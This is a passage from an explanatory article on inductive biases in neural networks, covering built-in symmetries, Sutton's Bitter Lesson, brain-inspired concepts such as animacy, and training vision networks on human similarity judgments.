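Digits are simple for these networks because they consist of a few bright strokes in predictable places. Fur may be simple for a convolutional network because a small patch is enough to recognise it, whereas an outline extends across the whole picture. Someone who has handled cats may find the outline simpler. The choice of network affects which rules are simple, much as the choice of programming language affects Kolmogorov complexity.

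*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* goes further and treats simplicity as a warning. It argues that nature took millions of years to solve problems like vision, so a trivial solution probably depends on a shortcut. It proposes using a very small network to detect shortcuts, since anything such a network can learn may be too easy. But some correct rules are easy too. For example, a small network that recognises oranges by their colour and roundness may have learned a correct rule.

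### Built-in symmetry

Engineers can also build in a specific invariant. A network is equivariant to a change, such as a shift or a rotation, if applying the change to the input changes the output in a corresponding way. For example, if a cat in an image moves to the right, a shift-equivariant network's map of the cat's location also shifts to the right. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same.

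Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition from 2012, are the most successful example. Their design makes them equivariant to shifts. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared them with vision transformers, which lack this constraint. The transformers did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size after training on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet. When both kinds of network were trained on the same collection of about 300 million photographs, the best transformer scored 88.6 per cent on ImageNet and a large convolutional network scored 87.5 per cent.

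In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and matched transformers that had used a comparable amount of computation. The convolutional networks' built-in structure no longer gave them an advantage at that scale, but it also wasn't the handicap that many people had concluded it becomes when data are plentiful.

Transformers can also learn the symmetry. Wilson describes a 2023 finding by Nate Gruver and colleagues that trained vision transformers can be even more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks. This is possible because convolutional networks usually shrink the picture between layers, for instance by keeping every second value, which can make their built-in symmetry inexact. Keeping every second value reduces a row of pixels 0, 1, 0, 1 to 0, 0, but if the row shifts by one pixel to 1, 0, 1, 0, the result is 1, 1.

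Johann Brehmer and colleagues tested in 2024 whether building an exact symmetry into a network still helps at larger scales. They trained transformers to predict how simulated rigid objects interact, which doesn't depend on where the scene is or which way it faces. Some of the transformers were equivariant, meaning they had this symmetry built in. These needed fewer examples, but the ordinary ones caught up when trained with data augmentation and enough passes through the data. With equal computation, the equivariant networks did better at every level tested. Abundant data can therefore replace a correct built-in symmetry, but learning the symmetry takes more computation.

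Building the wrong symmetry into a network causes errors that no amount of data can remove. For example, a digit-reading network that must give the same answer when a picture is turned upside down can't distinguish a 6 from a 9. If all ten digits are equally common, these two make up 20 per cent of the pictures and the network gets at least half of them wrong, so its error rate can't fall below 10 per cent. Augmenting the training data with upside-down copies would teach an unconstrained network much the same mistake.

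A soft bias avoids most of this drawback. Designers can create one by starting with a general network and penalising it for departing from the symmetric design. Wilson describes an experiment in which a network with a soft bias toward rotational symmetry predicted the properties of molecules as well as one with a hard constraint. It needed very little data to become almost perfectly symmetric. When the symmetry held only approximately or not at all, the network with the soft bias did much better than the one with the hard constraint.

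### Scale, structure or people

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, but general methods that use more computation eventually do better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. On this view, engineers should stop designing biases and let large-scale learning find them. Transformers that learn to handle shifted pictures and language models that learn grammar without built-in rules are good evidence for this.

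But a machine learns only the biases that help it with its training data, and a preference for shape doesn't help with pictures of ordinary cats and elephants. Sutton's history also covers systems that could use ever more computation and, in most cases, more data or practice, so it is weaker evidence about what a learner needs when it has only as much speech as a child hears. Even in vision, the successful systems he described kept convolution.

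Others look to brains for more structure to build in. In *Engineering a less artificial intelligence* (2019), Fabian Sinz and colleagues argued that brains generalise across much larger changes in their input than networks do. They attributed this to brains' better inductive biases and suggested that neuroscience could help engineers copy them. Some of the best evidence for building in a bias comes from the Zero-shot World Model, though its creators put the structure into the prediction task and the readout, not into a brain-like network.

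In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning*, Treger and Ullman (2025) tried building the concept of animacy into a network. Networks were shown an actor moving towards one of two objects, which then swapped places, and had to predict the actor's next move. Animate actors, such as a girl, moved towards the same object again, while inanimate ones, such as a suitcase, moved to the same place as before. A network that received the label "animate" or "inanimate" with each actor predicted perfectly after 100 passes through 320 examples. An otherwise identical network without the labels reached about 80 per cent accuracy after 1,000 passes, and only 87 per cent with four times as many examples.

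The labels came without explanation, so the network had to learn how to use them. But the researchers had chosen the one distinction that determined the answer. Outside such an experiment, engineers have to guess which distinction or brain property matters, and a wrong guess can do as much harm as a wrong symmetry. The experiment also doesn't show whether the concept has to be inborn, since a network could learn it in earlier training.

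A third approach takes preferences directly from people instead of guessing them. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues first trained a network to pick the odd one out of three pictures as people do. They used this network to generate a much larger set of artificial choices, then trained existing vision networks to agree with those choices. The resulting networks matched people better on both broad and fine distinctions. The human preferences also helped them learn categories from a few examples and recognise objects in out-of-distribution tests.

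This method gives each picture a fixed position among the others, but people's judgments change with the context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The model without context picked the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When people compared the pictures with a picture of a deer, the canoe became the odd one out.

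Their solution is to let the context change how much each feature counts. Suppose each picture has two scores, one for how much it shows an animal and one for how much it shows a vehicle, with (1, 0) for the dog, (0, 1) for the canoe and (0.6, 0.8) for the cart. Multiplying matching scores and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.6 between dog and cart and 0.8 between canoe and cart, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer doubles the weight of the animal feature, the similarity between dog and cart rises to 1.2 and the canoe becomes the odd one out.

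Born and colleagues' model learned such weightings from human choices and was up to 15 per cent more accurate than a version without context. The networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already adjusted to human judgments also improved. The test was bound to favour context somewhat, because people had originally picked the two pictures most similar to a central one, and the researchers counted an unpicked picture as the odd one out. Still, the test shows that a single fixed set of similarities can't capture what people treat as alike.

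Human preferences may also be wrong for some tasks. People may not notice the differences that matter for judging whether two molecules will behave alike or whether a scan shows early disease. Training a network to see molecules and scans as people do could teach it to ignore those differences.
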